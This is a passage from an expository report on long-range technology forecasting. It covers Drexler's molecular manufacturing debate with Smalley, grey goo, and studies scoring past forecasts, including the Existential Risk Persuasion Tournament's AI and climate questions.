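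One weakness of the method is that a margin covers only the quantities the designer thought to include. Our rocket can tolerate heavy tanks, but it has no margin against combustion instability, the violent pressure waves that destroyed many early engines, because the equation contains no term for it. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, recommend stating every assumption and trade-off openly, partly so that readers can compare the design with their own knowledge of what is possible. This helps if some reader knows about the missing effect, but if nobody does, only an experiment will reveal it.

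### How molecular manufacturing would work

Drexler has written mainly about molecular manufacturing, which means building things by guiding each chemical reaction to a chosen place. *Molecular engineering* (Drexler, 1981) proposed starting from biology. Proteins already act as tiny machines in cells, so chemists who could design new ones could make machinery that positions reactive molecules with atomic precision. His thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), and *Nanosystems*, the book based on it, describe a much later stage, in which the machinery is stiff and dry.

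A chemist normally mixes molecules in a liquid and relies on heat to make them collide. In Drexler's scheme, a mechanical arm holds a reactive molecule and brings it to one spot on the workpiece, a process he calls mechanosynthesis. In one proposed reaction, the arm pushes a carbon group into a strained bond on the surface, where it attaches without further force. The arm then twists 90 degrees, which breaks one of the two bonds still holding the group to the tool, and pulls away to break the other. Conveyors would bring in new molecules, computers would control the motion, and larger arms would join small parts into bigger ones. The whole system, called a nanofactory, would fit on a desk.

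Its productivity would come from the small size of its parts. If an arm moves at a metre per second, a one-metre stroke takes a second and a one-micrometre stroke takes a millionth of a second. Parts a millionth the length can therefore make a million times as many strokes per second, and a kilogram of them can process material a million times as fast as a kilogram of the larger parts.

Heat shakes everything at this scale, so the arm might miss its target. According to textbook physics, an arm of stiffness k at temperature T typically strays by a distance of √(k_B T / k), where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The table gives the result at room temperature and assumes that the arm makes a mistake if it strays more than 0.125 nanometres (billionths of a metre) along one direction, slightly less than the length of a bond in diamond. The last column assumes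 one placement for each of the 50 trillion atoms in a billionth of a gram of diamond.

| Stiffness of the arm | Typical wander | Chance of a miss | Misses per nanogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 newtons per metre | 0.029 nm | 1 in 71,000 | 700 million |
| 10 newtons per metre | 0.020 nm | 1 in 1.2 billion | 40,000 |
| 20 newtons per metre | 0.014 nm | 1 in 270 million billion | 0.0002 |

This illustrates why Drexler chose stiff, diamond-like materials over the soft ones that living cells use. Doubling the stiffness turns thousands of errors into practically none, so a designer can easily get a large safety margin. For the same reason, a design would fail if its designer had overestimated the stiffness by a factor of two. The calculation also gives only the chance that the arm reaches the right place. It doesn't give the chance that the right reaction happens there, which was the subject of most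 of the later dispute.

### Smalley's objections

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes (hollow molecules of carbon), argued in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that Drexler's machines could never work. He had once been more favourable, and *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, by Robert Freitas, quotes him as saying that above one nanometre the idea "almost certainly will work". Drexler and several colleagues published a rebuttal later in 2001. The exchange ended with four letters in *Chemical & Engineering News*, which Baum (2003) introduces in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

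Smalley's first objection was **fat fingers**. He argued that a machine would have to hold every atom taking part in a reaction to control it, and that the fingers, themselves made of atoms, would not all fit around the reaction. His second objection was **sticky fingers**: an atom would bond to the finger holding it and could not be released. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold whole molecules, whose atoms stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes and ribosomes, which build proteins in cells, do precise chemistry without gripping individual atoms.

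This reply answers the objection as Smalley first put it. He had some excuse for the misreading, because Drexler's 1986 book describes assemblers placing atoms in almost any reasonable arrangement. Smalley took the reply as a concession that fingers were impossible, and then argued that a molecule would need even more fingers because it has several atoms to control.

Smalley next asked whether the machine would need water. If it used something like an enzyme, it presumably would, and then it could not make silicon, steel or anything else that water-based life cannot make. If it worked without water, it would depend on "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries". Drexler answered that a nanofactory contains no enzymes. Chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without them, sometimes by depositing vapour on a surface, and he proposed to add control over position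 to such chemistry. In June 2004 he wrote that he knew of no scientist who would endorse the claim that controlled synthesis needs water, according to *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, a notice from the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded. The water objection does look weak as a general law, but if a nanofactory works without water, ribosomes lose much of their value as a precedent. They show that molecular machines can build things in water out of amino acids, which is a very different task from building diamond in a vacuum.

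Smalley also asked how the machine would detect errors and replace damaged parts. Drexler treated this as a systems engineering problem, to be solved with spare components and designs that tolerate failures, as in any large factory.

The most lasting objection concerns selectivity. Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, but usually not the desired one, because many atoms have to move in the right way at once and an arm controls only a few directions of motion. Drexler had already said that when a reaction gives the wrong product, the designer should change the conditions or choose a different product. Smalley thought the list of reactions that would work reliably must be "a very, very short list". *Nanomedicine, Volume I* notes that Drexler himself had written in 1986 that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist". But a nanofactory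 needs enough reliable reactions to make its own parts, and neither man could show how many there were.

The two men also had different burdens of proof. Drexler needed one design that works, whereas Smalley, who claimed impossibility, had to rule out every design. His finger argument ruled out only machines with fingers. In his last letter he treated Drexler's failure to give a working strategy as an implicit admission that the idea could not work, but the lack of a strategy does not show that an idea is impossible. However, nobody had a complete working design, and a proposal that has survived criticism on paper may still fail because of an effect that its author and critics both missed. The physicist Richard Jones takes a position between the two in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*. He finds no obvious errors in *Nanosystems* and no obvious breach of physical law, but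 he sees difficulties and thinks other approaches could work too, such as applying the operating principles of living cells to synthetic materials.

### The 2006 assessment and the state of the art

In 2003, Drexler asked for an independent scientific review. Congress ordered a similar review that December, but asked only about "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves into structures. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) found that self-assembly was already feasible for materials and simple devices, but would fail for very complex products because it has no way to correct errors and the chance that some part goes wrong rises with the number of parts. The committee then chose to consider the wider question of machines that build with molecular precision.

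Its members found that Drexler's arguments used accepted scientific knowledge, and they identified no mistakes. They still found feasibility hard to evaluate, because many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated. They noted that a computer model can show that a structure would be stable once built, but not how to build it. They concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency that such systems would eventually reach, and they recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

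The committee's answer is more useful than the debate was, though it can sound like a refusal to answer, because it separates different claims that the word "possible" can cover. Scientists had already shown that a machine can carry out some reactions at chosen sites. One group had used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to drive every step of a simple organic reaction. Another had covered silicon with a single layer of hydrogen and removed selected hydrogen atoms, and Australian researchers had used gaps made this way to place single phosphorus atoms in a silicon crystal. Whether computers or houses could be built cheaply in this way was a separate question, and most nanoscale scientists thought it was too early to predict the answer.

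Twenty years later, the first claim is better supported and the second is still open. The phosphorus method is now used to make experimental quantum computers. In 2025 the Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing reported a processor with eleven qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, made from phosphorus atoms in silicon. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went partly to David Baker for designing new proteins by computer, the ability Drexler wanted to start with in 1981. As of 2026 there is still no nanofactory, and a processor based on a few precisely placed atoms is a long way from a nanogram of diamond, which contains 50 trillion atoms.

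The committee made one dated projection, which it based on a trend. It calculated that if chipmakers kept halving their smallest dimensions every five years from 90 nanometres, those dimensions would shrink to the size of atoms in about 40 years. At that rate, they would reach 5.6 nanometres by 2026. The narrowest wires on advanced chips are about 10 nanometres wide or more (names such as "2 nm" no longer describe the size of any part), so progress has been somewhat slower than projected.

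### Grey goo

The best-known danger of molecular manufacturing is grey goo, in which tiny machines escape and turn the living world into copies of themselves. Drexler warned of it in *Engines of Creation*, where he imagined an assembler, a molecular machine that carries its own instructions and can copy itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours and 36 doublings, one assembler would become 68 billion. He calculated that they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if they did not first run out of chemicals. A version that could feed on plants and animals would not run out so soon. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, prefers the name "global ecophagy", meaning the eating of the environment.

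This danger requires a machine that operates on its own in the open, finds energy and raw materials there, and contains everything else it needs to copy itself. Drexler had such machines in mind in 1986 because he was reasoning from biology, where cells do this. By 1992 he had moved to the nanofactory, whose parts are fixed in place and depend on outside supplies. A nanofactory could still make another nanofactory, so the number of factories could double repeatedly, but somebody would have to supply each copy with prepared chemicals and power. A nanofactory that leaked or broke would stop.

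The public went on discussing the 1986 machine. Remarks by the Prince of Wales in 2003 led to banner headlines about grey goo, as a member of a British working group on nanotechnology later recalled in Physics World. The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering had set up the group. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reports that many participants at the group's workshop thought self-replicating "nanorobots" were probably physically impossible. The group's final report, the Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), left such machines to an annex and concentrated on nanoparticles, tiny particles that companies were already making. Toxicologists could test nanoparticles on cells and animals, but they had no grey goo to test. The report called for urgent research on the effects of nanoparticles on health and the environment,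 and for regulation to limit exposure.

Chris Phoenix and Drexler published a different answer in the same summer, in a paper called *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. They still considered runaway replicators possible under the laws of physics, but argued that manufacturers would have no use for them. Machines that do not replicate themselves are simpler and more efficient, as Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, summarised the paper. He complained that talk of grey goo had diverted attention from serious issues, including strategic competition between countries. (Some ethicists have made a broader complaint about speculative nanotechnology, that it draws attention away from present problems.)

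The working group's participants and Drexler both played down the risk of grey goo, but their reasons have different consequences. If free-living replicators are impossible, nobody can make one, even on purpose. If they are merely unnecessary, as Phoenix and Drexler argued, an accident in a factory becomes very unlikely, but a government or terrorist group could still try to build one as a self-spreading weapon.

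The main hazard also changed with the design. An assembler operating in the open might escape, so the natural precautions are containment and a ban on machines that can feed themselves. A nanofactory would not escape, but its owner could choose what it makes. The Oxford Martin School's *Don’t count on nanotechnology to find the ‘fix’ for C02 emissions*, an account of Drexler's later work, describes the concern that such factories could start an arms race if they made accurate weapons at a fraction of today's cost. Containment rules written for the 1986 assembler would not address that risk. Both designs rest on much the same physics, so a feasibility study of molecular manufacturing in general could not have shown which hazard to prepare for. That depends on assumptions about the machine's design, which may change completely before anyone builds it.

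### From "physics allows it" to "plan for it"

Drexler has generally been careful about dates. The Oxford Martin School quotes his view that the time needed to reach these technologies "is unknown". In his own article for the school, he draws a fairly modest conclusion from the principles of physics, that it is urgent to *evaluate* the technology.

Others moved more quickly from arguing that a technology was possible to predicting when it would arrive. *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World*, in MIT Technology Review, says theoretical models provide assurance that molecular manufacturing breaks no physical law, and that its products are "probably" a few decades away. An undated paper from the company Zyvex Labs calls nanotechnology "almost certain" to arrive within twenty years. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, predicted that by the 2020s molecular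 assembly would provide tools against poverty, pollution and disease. The decade has three years left, and there is no sign of this. These dates came from judgements about funding and the pace of research, since the physics could not have supplied them. Readers may have trusted those judgements more than was warranted because they appeared beside a sound technical argument.

A feasibility argument changes only the first term in the product formula for risk, the chance that the technology is possible. A perfect proof would double the risk estimate of an analyst who had put that chance at 50%, and raise it a hundredfold for one who had put it at 1%. The increase could be larger if the proof also persuaded someone to build the technology. Feasibility arguments therefore matter most when people have dismissed a technology as impossible, which is perhaps why Smalley and Drexler argued so fiercely.

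Drexler gave a reason in 2003 why somebody would build molecular manufacturing when he wrote that a country that failed to develop it would in effect be disarming unilaterally. This argument is about rivalry between governments and gets no support from the physics. It may be right, but in the two decades since, no government is known to have started a programme on the scale it implies. Governments may have doubted the technology, found the first steps too expensive, or preferred weapons they could have sooner.

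Defenders of the method also choose examples that make the inference look safer than it is. Drexler compared his work to studies of spaceflight before Sputnik and calculations of nuclear chain reactions before the Manhattan Project, both of which led to working machines. The National Research Council's committee grouped Tsiolkovsky's work with studies of the space elevator, a cable running from the ground into space, which nobody has built. Project Orion's engineers spent several years around 1960 designing a spacecraft driven by nuclear explosions. Many of them thought it would fly, but the United States cancelled the project after the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere and in space. To estimate how often a technology permitted by physical law gets built, an analyst would need to count unbuilt designs as well as successes, and nobody has a complete list of the unbuilt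 ones. Freitas and Merkle, who support molecular manufacturing, similarly compare its development to climbing a mountain and warn that glimpsing the summit does not mean it is near.

### Bounds and missing steps

A feasibility argument can still give a risk analyst bounds on capability. A conservative design gives a lower bound, which applies only if somebody builds a machine at least as good as the one on paper. Physical law gives an upper bound. For example, replicators cannot double every 1,000 seconds for long, because each copy needs energy and raw material and releases heat. Whatever their design, the supply of sunlight and food limits how fast they could spread. The upper bound is more useful for ruling out a disaster because it holds even for designs that nobody has thought of.

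The argument also yields a list of steps that nobody has yet taken. Nelson and Shipbaugh (1995), in *The Potential of Nanotechnology for Molecular Manufacturing*, a RAND report, suggested that a careful feasibility assessment could prevent technological surprises from foreign countries. It can do so by showing officials what to look for. Drexler's 2003 letter sketches a sequence in which researchers would use self-assembly to make simple molecular machines in liquid, use those machines to gain limited control over where reactions happen, and then use that control to build better machines. Combining these steps with the gaps that the National Research Council's committee identified gives a list like the following.

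| Step | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Design new proteins to order | Done, mostly for medicine and research |
| Place single atoms at chosen sites on a surface | Done, slowly and in small numbers |
| Build a stiff three-dimensional part from many positioned reactions | No known demonstration |
| Use one such machine to make the parts of another | No known demonstration |
| Keep errors low at high speed and in large volumes | No known demonstration |

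An observer could learn more from some steps than from others. Protein design was the first step in Drexler's 1981 plan. Researchers achieved it about forty years later for their own reasons, and no nanofactory followed. An official who had treated it as a sign that one was coming would have raised the alarm too early. Researchers may also reach the goal without taking a particular step. The papers that the Foresight Institute (2007) collected for a technology roadmap cover more than a dozen approaches and related topics, including DNA, proteins, ordinary synthetic chemistry and scanning probes. An official who watched only the work on probes could miss progress made with DNA.

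A better sign is a step that every route must include. The fourth step in the table comes close, because molecular manufacturing cannot grow quickly, whatever materials it uses, until its machines can make the parts for more machines. But a sign this late may leave little time to respond. Earlier signs leave more time but produce more false alarms, and the feasibility argument provides no way to estimate how many years separate the steps. Biologists who later assessed mirror bacteria could list the missing steps with more confidence, because ordinary bacteria already show that all the parts of a living cell can work together.

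## How long-range technology forecasts have turned out

Extending trends and reading feasibility studies both depend on human judgement, because someone has to choose which trend to extend or decide how much a design on paper proves. An obvious way to test that judgement over long periods is to collect old forecasts and see what happened. Luke Muehlhauser tried this in his 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, looking for forecasts with a range of ten years or more, and concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from them.

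Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Whether that came true depends on how often a forecast can be wrong and still count as reliable. A 1972 prediction that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is much easier to score, because anyone can look up the level, which was about 370 in 2000 and passed 380 around 2005. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. One from 1980 was that 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000. People disagree about where a city ends, and the researchers who checked this forecast found two sources, neither of which had a figure for 2000.

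Forecasters also tended to write "possibly" or "likely" instead of giving a probability, and readers interpret these words very differently. Few of the exercises allow a comparison with a baseline. The organisers seldom planned to check the results, so the forecasters had little incentive to be accurate. Muehlhauser adds that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on hand-picked examples, with optimists listing old predictions that look prescient and sceptics listing failed ones.

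He knew of a few studies that had scored large collections of forecasts, and thought they all shared many of these problems. The problems matter most when comparing scores from different studies. Comparisons within a study are safer because the same judges applied the same rules to every forecast.

### Which inventions arrived

The best-known collection of long-range technology forecasts is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute. They listed one hundred innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight people with scientific experience in industry and universities to grade each item on a five-point scale. An item passed if its average grade was at least "Okay", the second-highest grade.

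About 45 of the hundred forecasts were right. The panel gave its highest grades to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, widespread use of computers in business, direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. It gave its lowest to those of human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and cheap defences against ballistic missiles. Albright also sorted the list into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right. In each of the other fields, which included health, materials, aerospace and defence, about half or fewer were right.

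Getting 45% right would be impressive for a list of long shots, but Kahn and Wiener did not think they were listing long shots. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion arguing that each innovation had "a great likelihood" of arriving by 2000, and that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the items to come true. Suppose they had given every item a 90% chance. Their Brier score would have been

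0.45 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.55 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.45.

Somebody who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and lower is better.

Muehlhauser admits that his reading is uncertain. Kahn and Wiener may have meant only that most of the items had a good chance, perhaps as low as 65%, and on that reading they would have scored 0.29. However, the book also describes 25 "less likely" innovations as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means chances between 17% and 83%, so the hundred items on the main list should have had chances above 83%. Kahn and Wiener were overconfident on any of these readings, and badly overconfident on the most natural one.

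Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a much more encouraging result. Both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory. They collected 81 forecasts about 2020 from sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists then judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world. A prototype that had passed its tests counted as existing, and a partly correct forecast earned partial credit. The average score was 0.76, and 66 of the 81 forecasts were at least half right.

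Some of these forecasts were easy. The largest share came from a book that the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon published in 2000. He predicted that a drone would carry a laser designator, which marks a target for guided weapons, but the US Air Force had already fitted designators to Predator drones in 1999. He also predicted a precision-guided mortar round, which the Swedish army had owned since the mid-1990s. Kott and Perconti did not ask how many of the 81 forecasts an informed reader of the time would have thought obvious, so it is hard to say how much foresight a score of 0.76 represents. They probably lowered the score by removing the forecasters' caveats, which turned "it is possible, if research goes well" into a flat prediction, and by scoring the list two years before its target date.

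They also report that 72 of the 81 forecasts, or 89%, were in areas where research had advanced and was still active. This is a much weaker test, since a forecast of fusion power would have passed it in every decade since the 1950s.

### Computers against everything else

The difference between fields is more informative than the averages. In Kott and Perconti's study, forecasts about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems scored 0.87 on average, while forecasts about weapons, armour and vehicles scored 0.65. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 4% of the time, even on the less favourable of their two tests.

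Contradictory predictions in the list slightly exaggerate the gap. The lowest-scoring category, weapons aimed at targets in direct view, averaged 0.50. Its nine statements include a prediction that combat aircraft would carry powerful lasers and a prediction that no ground or air vehicle would have laser weapons. They include a similar pair about electromagnetic guns. At most one statement in each pair could be true, so the category could not have averaged more than about 0.78. But these pairs lowered the total score of the 43 physical forecasts by at most two points, and adding two points would raise their average only to about 0.70.

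Forecasts about computers were more accurate than forecasts about other technologies in three separate collections. Albright found this pattern in the 1967 list. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) found it for computers and robots in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, but could not explain it from their data. Kott and Perconti also found it, and they call the reasons far from obvious.

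Albright suggests that computing was predictable because its costs were already falling steadily in 1967 while its capabilities rose. This is consistent with hindcasts of cost trends, which show that a long record is useful for forecasting. A fast trend also makes it easier to predict whether something will exist by a given year, because even a large error about its difficulty changes the predicted date only slightly, as with METR's series.

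The computing forecasts may have scored better because they were broader, which made them easier to satisfy. "Pervasive business use of computers", for example, is a broader claim than "human hibernation for months". The panel would have had to grade equally specific forecasts in every field to rule out this explanation.

### Early, late or never

All of these scores measure whether something arrived, but Fye and colleagues also checked when. Each forecast in their collection named a year, and they counted it as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast range (the time from the forecast to the named year) before or after that year. For a forecast made in 2000 about 2020, the event had to happen between 2014 and 2026.

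According to Kott and Perconti's account of the study, about 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded by this rule, but only 14% of those eleven or more years ahead did. The permitted error grows with the range, so the success rate would have stayed the same if forecasters' errors had grown in proportion to the time ahead. The errors must therefore have grown faster than that.

Fye and colleagues also found that quantitative methods, such as fitting a trend, produced the most accurate forecasts. But when they considered only whether the event had happened at all, expert forecasts did best. They conclude that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are better at predicting when. This is plausible, but the experts may just have chosen safer events to predict, and the study had no baseline to check for this.

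They also found that forecasters overestimated the time to an event about as often as they underestimated it. This result may understate forecasters' optimism, because presumably only events that have happened can count as early or late. That would exclude forecasts of technologies that never arrive, which are the most serious cases of optimism.

The 14% from Fye and colleagues and the 76% from Kott and Perconti measure different things, though readers often compare them, as Kott and Perconti do themselves. In the earlier example of a forecast made in 2000 about 2020, if the technology arrives in 2010, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as entirely true because the technology exists by the target date. Fye and colleagues would count the forecast as a failure because the technology came four years too soon for their window. If the technology arrives in 2025, Fye and colleagues would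 count the forecast as a success, and Kott and Perconti would not.

| Study | Forecasts | Typical range | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | Kahn and Wiener's list of 100, from 1967 | 33 years | Panel's average grade is "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Dated forecasts from many documents | Up to 10 years | Event falls within 30% of the range around the stated year | 38–39% |
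| Fye and colleagues | The same collection | 11 years or more | Same rule | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military forecasts from the 1990s | 20–30 years | Technology exists by 2020, with partial credit | 0.76 |

Open Philanthropy funded a follow-up, focused on long-range forecasts, to the study by Fye and colleagues. It scored every forecast as a claim about the year in which an event would first occur, even when the forecaster had meant something else. Muehlhauser found that many of the resulting verdicts made little sense, and he advises against drawing major conclusions from the follow-up.

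None of these studies gives the forecasters' probabilities, so none can measure calibration. They also ignore technologies that nobody predicted, so a list in which every prediction came true might still have missed the most important inventions of its period. Kott and Perconti consider this omission the most serious limitation of their work, since a country can suffer as much from failing to expect a weapon as from expecting one that never arrives. For a risk analyst, failing to expect a dangerous technology is arguably worse, because it could be catastrophic, while preparing for one that never arrives wastes money.

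### Does expertise help?

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared half a century of American predictions with what had happened since. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject made no difference. Predictions that things would stay the same were no more accurate than predictions of change.

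Psychologists have since studied long-range forecasts stated as probabilities. Philip Tetlock, who began studying expert political judgement in the 1980s, was pessimistic about such forecasts for many years. In 2015 he and Dan Gardner wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could predict political or economic events ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". Some of the 25-year forecasts from his research came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024), and the results were better than he had led people to expect.

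The forecasters gave probabilities for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Thirteen people in 1988 judged whether each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly declare that it had nuclear weapons and back this with a test. Thirty-four people answered similar questions in 1997, along with 40 about whether particular borders would change or regions would secede. Some forecasters were specialists in the subject, and the others were well-educated generalists.

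Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters' Brier scores with two baselines. The "no change" baseline gives every event a probability of zero. The base-rate baseline gives each event a probability equal to how often events in its group actually happened, which makes it hard to beat because nobody could have known those frequencies in advance.

| Question | Range | No change | Base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
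|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

At 25 years, the nuclear specialists' error was half that of the base-rate forecast, so their forecast horizon on this question was longer than 25 years by either baseline. They showed no skill at five years, but only because almost nothing happened in that time for them to predict. On borders, the specialists did no better than the generalists, and at 25 years both groups were only slightly more accurate than the base-rate forecast.

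The nuclear specialists did better than the generalists without overpredicting proliferation. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for the generalists. One forecaster explained in 1997 that many states could build a bomb but that powerful forces deterred them. The forecaster was worried about India and Pakistan, which were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers, and about North Korea, which was "5 to 10 years away". India and Pakistan tested weapons the following year, and North Korea did so in 2006. The forecaster's reasoning was mostly about which states would want a bomb badly enough to defy the pressure against it, and hardly considered which were able to make one.

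The border specialists had no similar advantage. Tetlock and colleagues suggest this is because the requirements for making a bomb follow from well-understood science, while political scientists know much less about what causes borders to change. This explanation may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and two subjects are too few to test it.

The researchers acknowledge many weaknesses in the study. It was a sideline because few people expected to find any skill at 25 years. Only four nuclear specialists took part in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and forecasters rushed, spending about a minute on each country. Only three countries changed their nuclear status, and they account for the five positive outcomes in the 25-year results because forecasters considered two of them in both years. The researchers also chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance. They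 accept that a sceptic could attribute the success to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

They nevertheless fit a curve to the growth of error and project it forward. On this projection, nuclear specialists forecasting a hundred years ahead would still beat someone who always says 50%, while forecasts about borders would fall to that level just after fifty years. However, always saying 50% is a very weak baseline for rare events. It scores 0.25, which is worse than the 0.12 that always predicting "no change" scored on the nuclear questions at 25 years, without any knowledge of the subject.

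### Rare disasters

The study's forecasters had to choose probabilities in steps of ten percentage points, so anyone who thought an event had a 3% chance had to answer zero. About 65% of all the answers were zero. This rounding does little harm when the subject is border disputes, but risk analysts need to distinguish a 3% chance from zero.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within the next ten years. The nuclear specialists said 5% on average and the generalists 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists received the better score. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the generalists would have scored better, with 0.73 to the specialists' 0.85 (lower is better). The specialists' better score therefore depended on a single outcome that was likely even if the generalists' estimate was correct.

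Tetlock and colleagues recommend scoring forecasts of catastrophes with a logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. If a disaster happens, the Brier score penalizes a forecaster who gave it a 0.1% chance only slightly more than one who gave it 5%. The logarithmic score penalizes the 0.1% forecast more than twice as heavily as the 5% one. They prefer it for catastrophes because society would rather not have forecasters who treat a small chance as no chance.

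The study also tested whether people's risk estimates rose over longer periods as the compounding formula requires. Those who gave an event at least a 10% chance within five years usually raised the figure too little for 10 and 25 years. They may have stuck too closely to their first number or expected the danger to fade. The nuclear specialists' estimates came closest to the formula.

### Three years of AI and climate technology

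The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, asked directly about technologies that people fear or hope for. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised it, brought together 169 people. Some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear war or pandemics, and others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Participants tried to persuade each other as well as to be right. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, which the institute analyses in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarises in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

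Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability each assigned to the results that AI systems went on to achieve.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
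| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Progress in the same language models lay behind all four results, so a forecaster who misjudged that progress once would have been wrong every time. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities, which gives 1 in 32,000 for the combined result, would wrongly treat the tests as independent. The mistake was still large for forecasts that looked about three years ahead or less.

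Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters both assigned too little probability to the scores that AI systems would reach on tests such as MATH. By the second year the AI experts were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated the scores. The best-calibrated forecasts came from Steinhardt and from the combined predictions on Metaculus, a public forecasting website.

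Both superforecasters and experts overestimated progress on the tournament's questions about climate technology, and the experts were further off. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had predicted 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much. These results are evidence against a general rule that forecasters underestimate technology and that one should listen to the people who build it.

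The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on both AI and climate, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. An analyst who follows the experts is therefore partly assuming that the technology will progress quickly.

Individual forecasters in either group failed to beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules predict these well. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate, and there is weak evidence that it beat "no change", but it did not beat "the trend continues". Knowledge still helped, since members of the public who answered the same questions did far worse than either group.

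The organisers had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose views on catastrophe to trust. Participants disagreed widely about the risks to humanity by 2100, but the correlations between their accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risk were all close to zero. If the most accurate participants had clustered at one end, that would have been some reason to move towards their views. As it is, the tournament cannot yet settle the dispute about how much policymakers should rely on such probabilities.

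This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the questions looked at most about three years ahead, while 2100 was 78 years away. Most of them were also only about whether a technology would reach some level. A participant who knew a great deal about test scores could still know very little about whether people will manage to control the systems that achieve them.

The next group of questions comes due in 2030 and will test forecasts made up to eight years ahead. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written extensively about advanced AI, will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The errors on the AI tests are good reason to think both figures are too low, but the climate questions are a reason not to correct every forecast in the same direction.

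### Which questions have been predictable

Forecasters looking twenty or more years ahead have done best at predicting whether an information technology that was already improving steadily would exist by a given date. They have also done well at predicting which of a short list of countries would acquire a known weapon. In both cases they could rely on something that changed slowly, such as a rate of improvement or a government's motives. Without such a guide, about half of the confident predictions have failed, and predictions of the exact year have failed more often.

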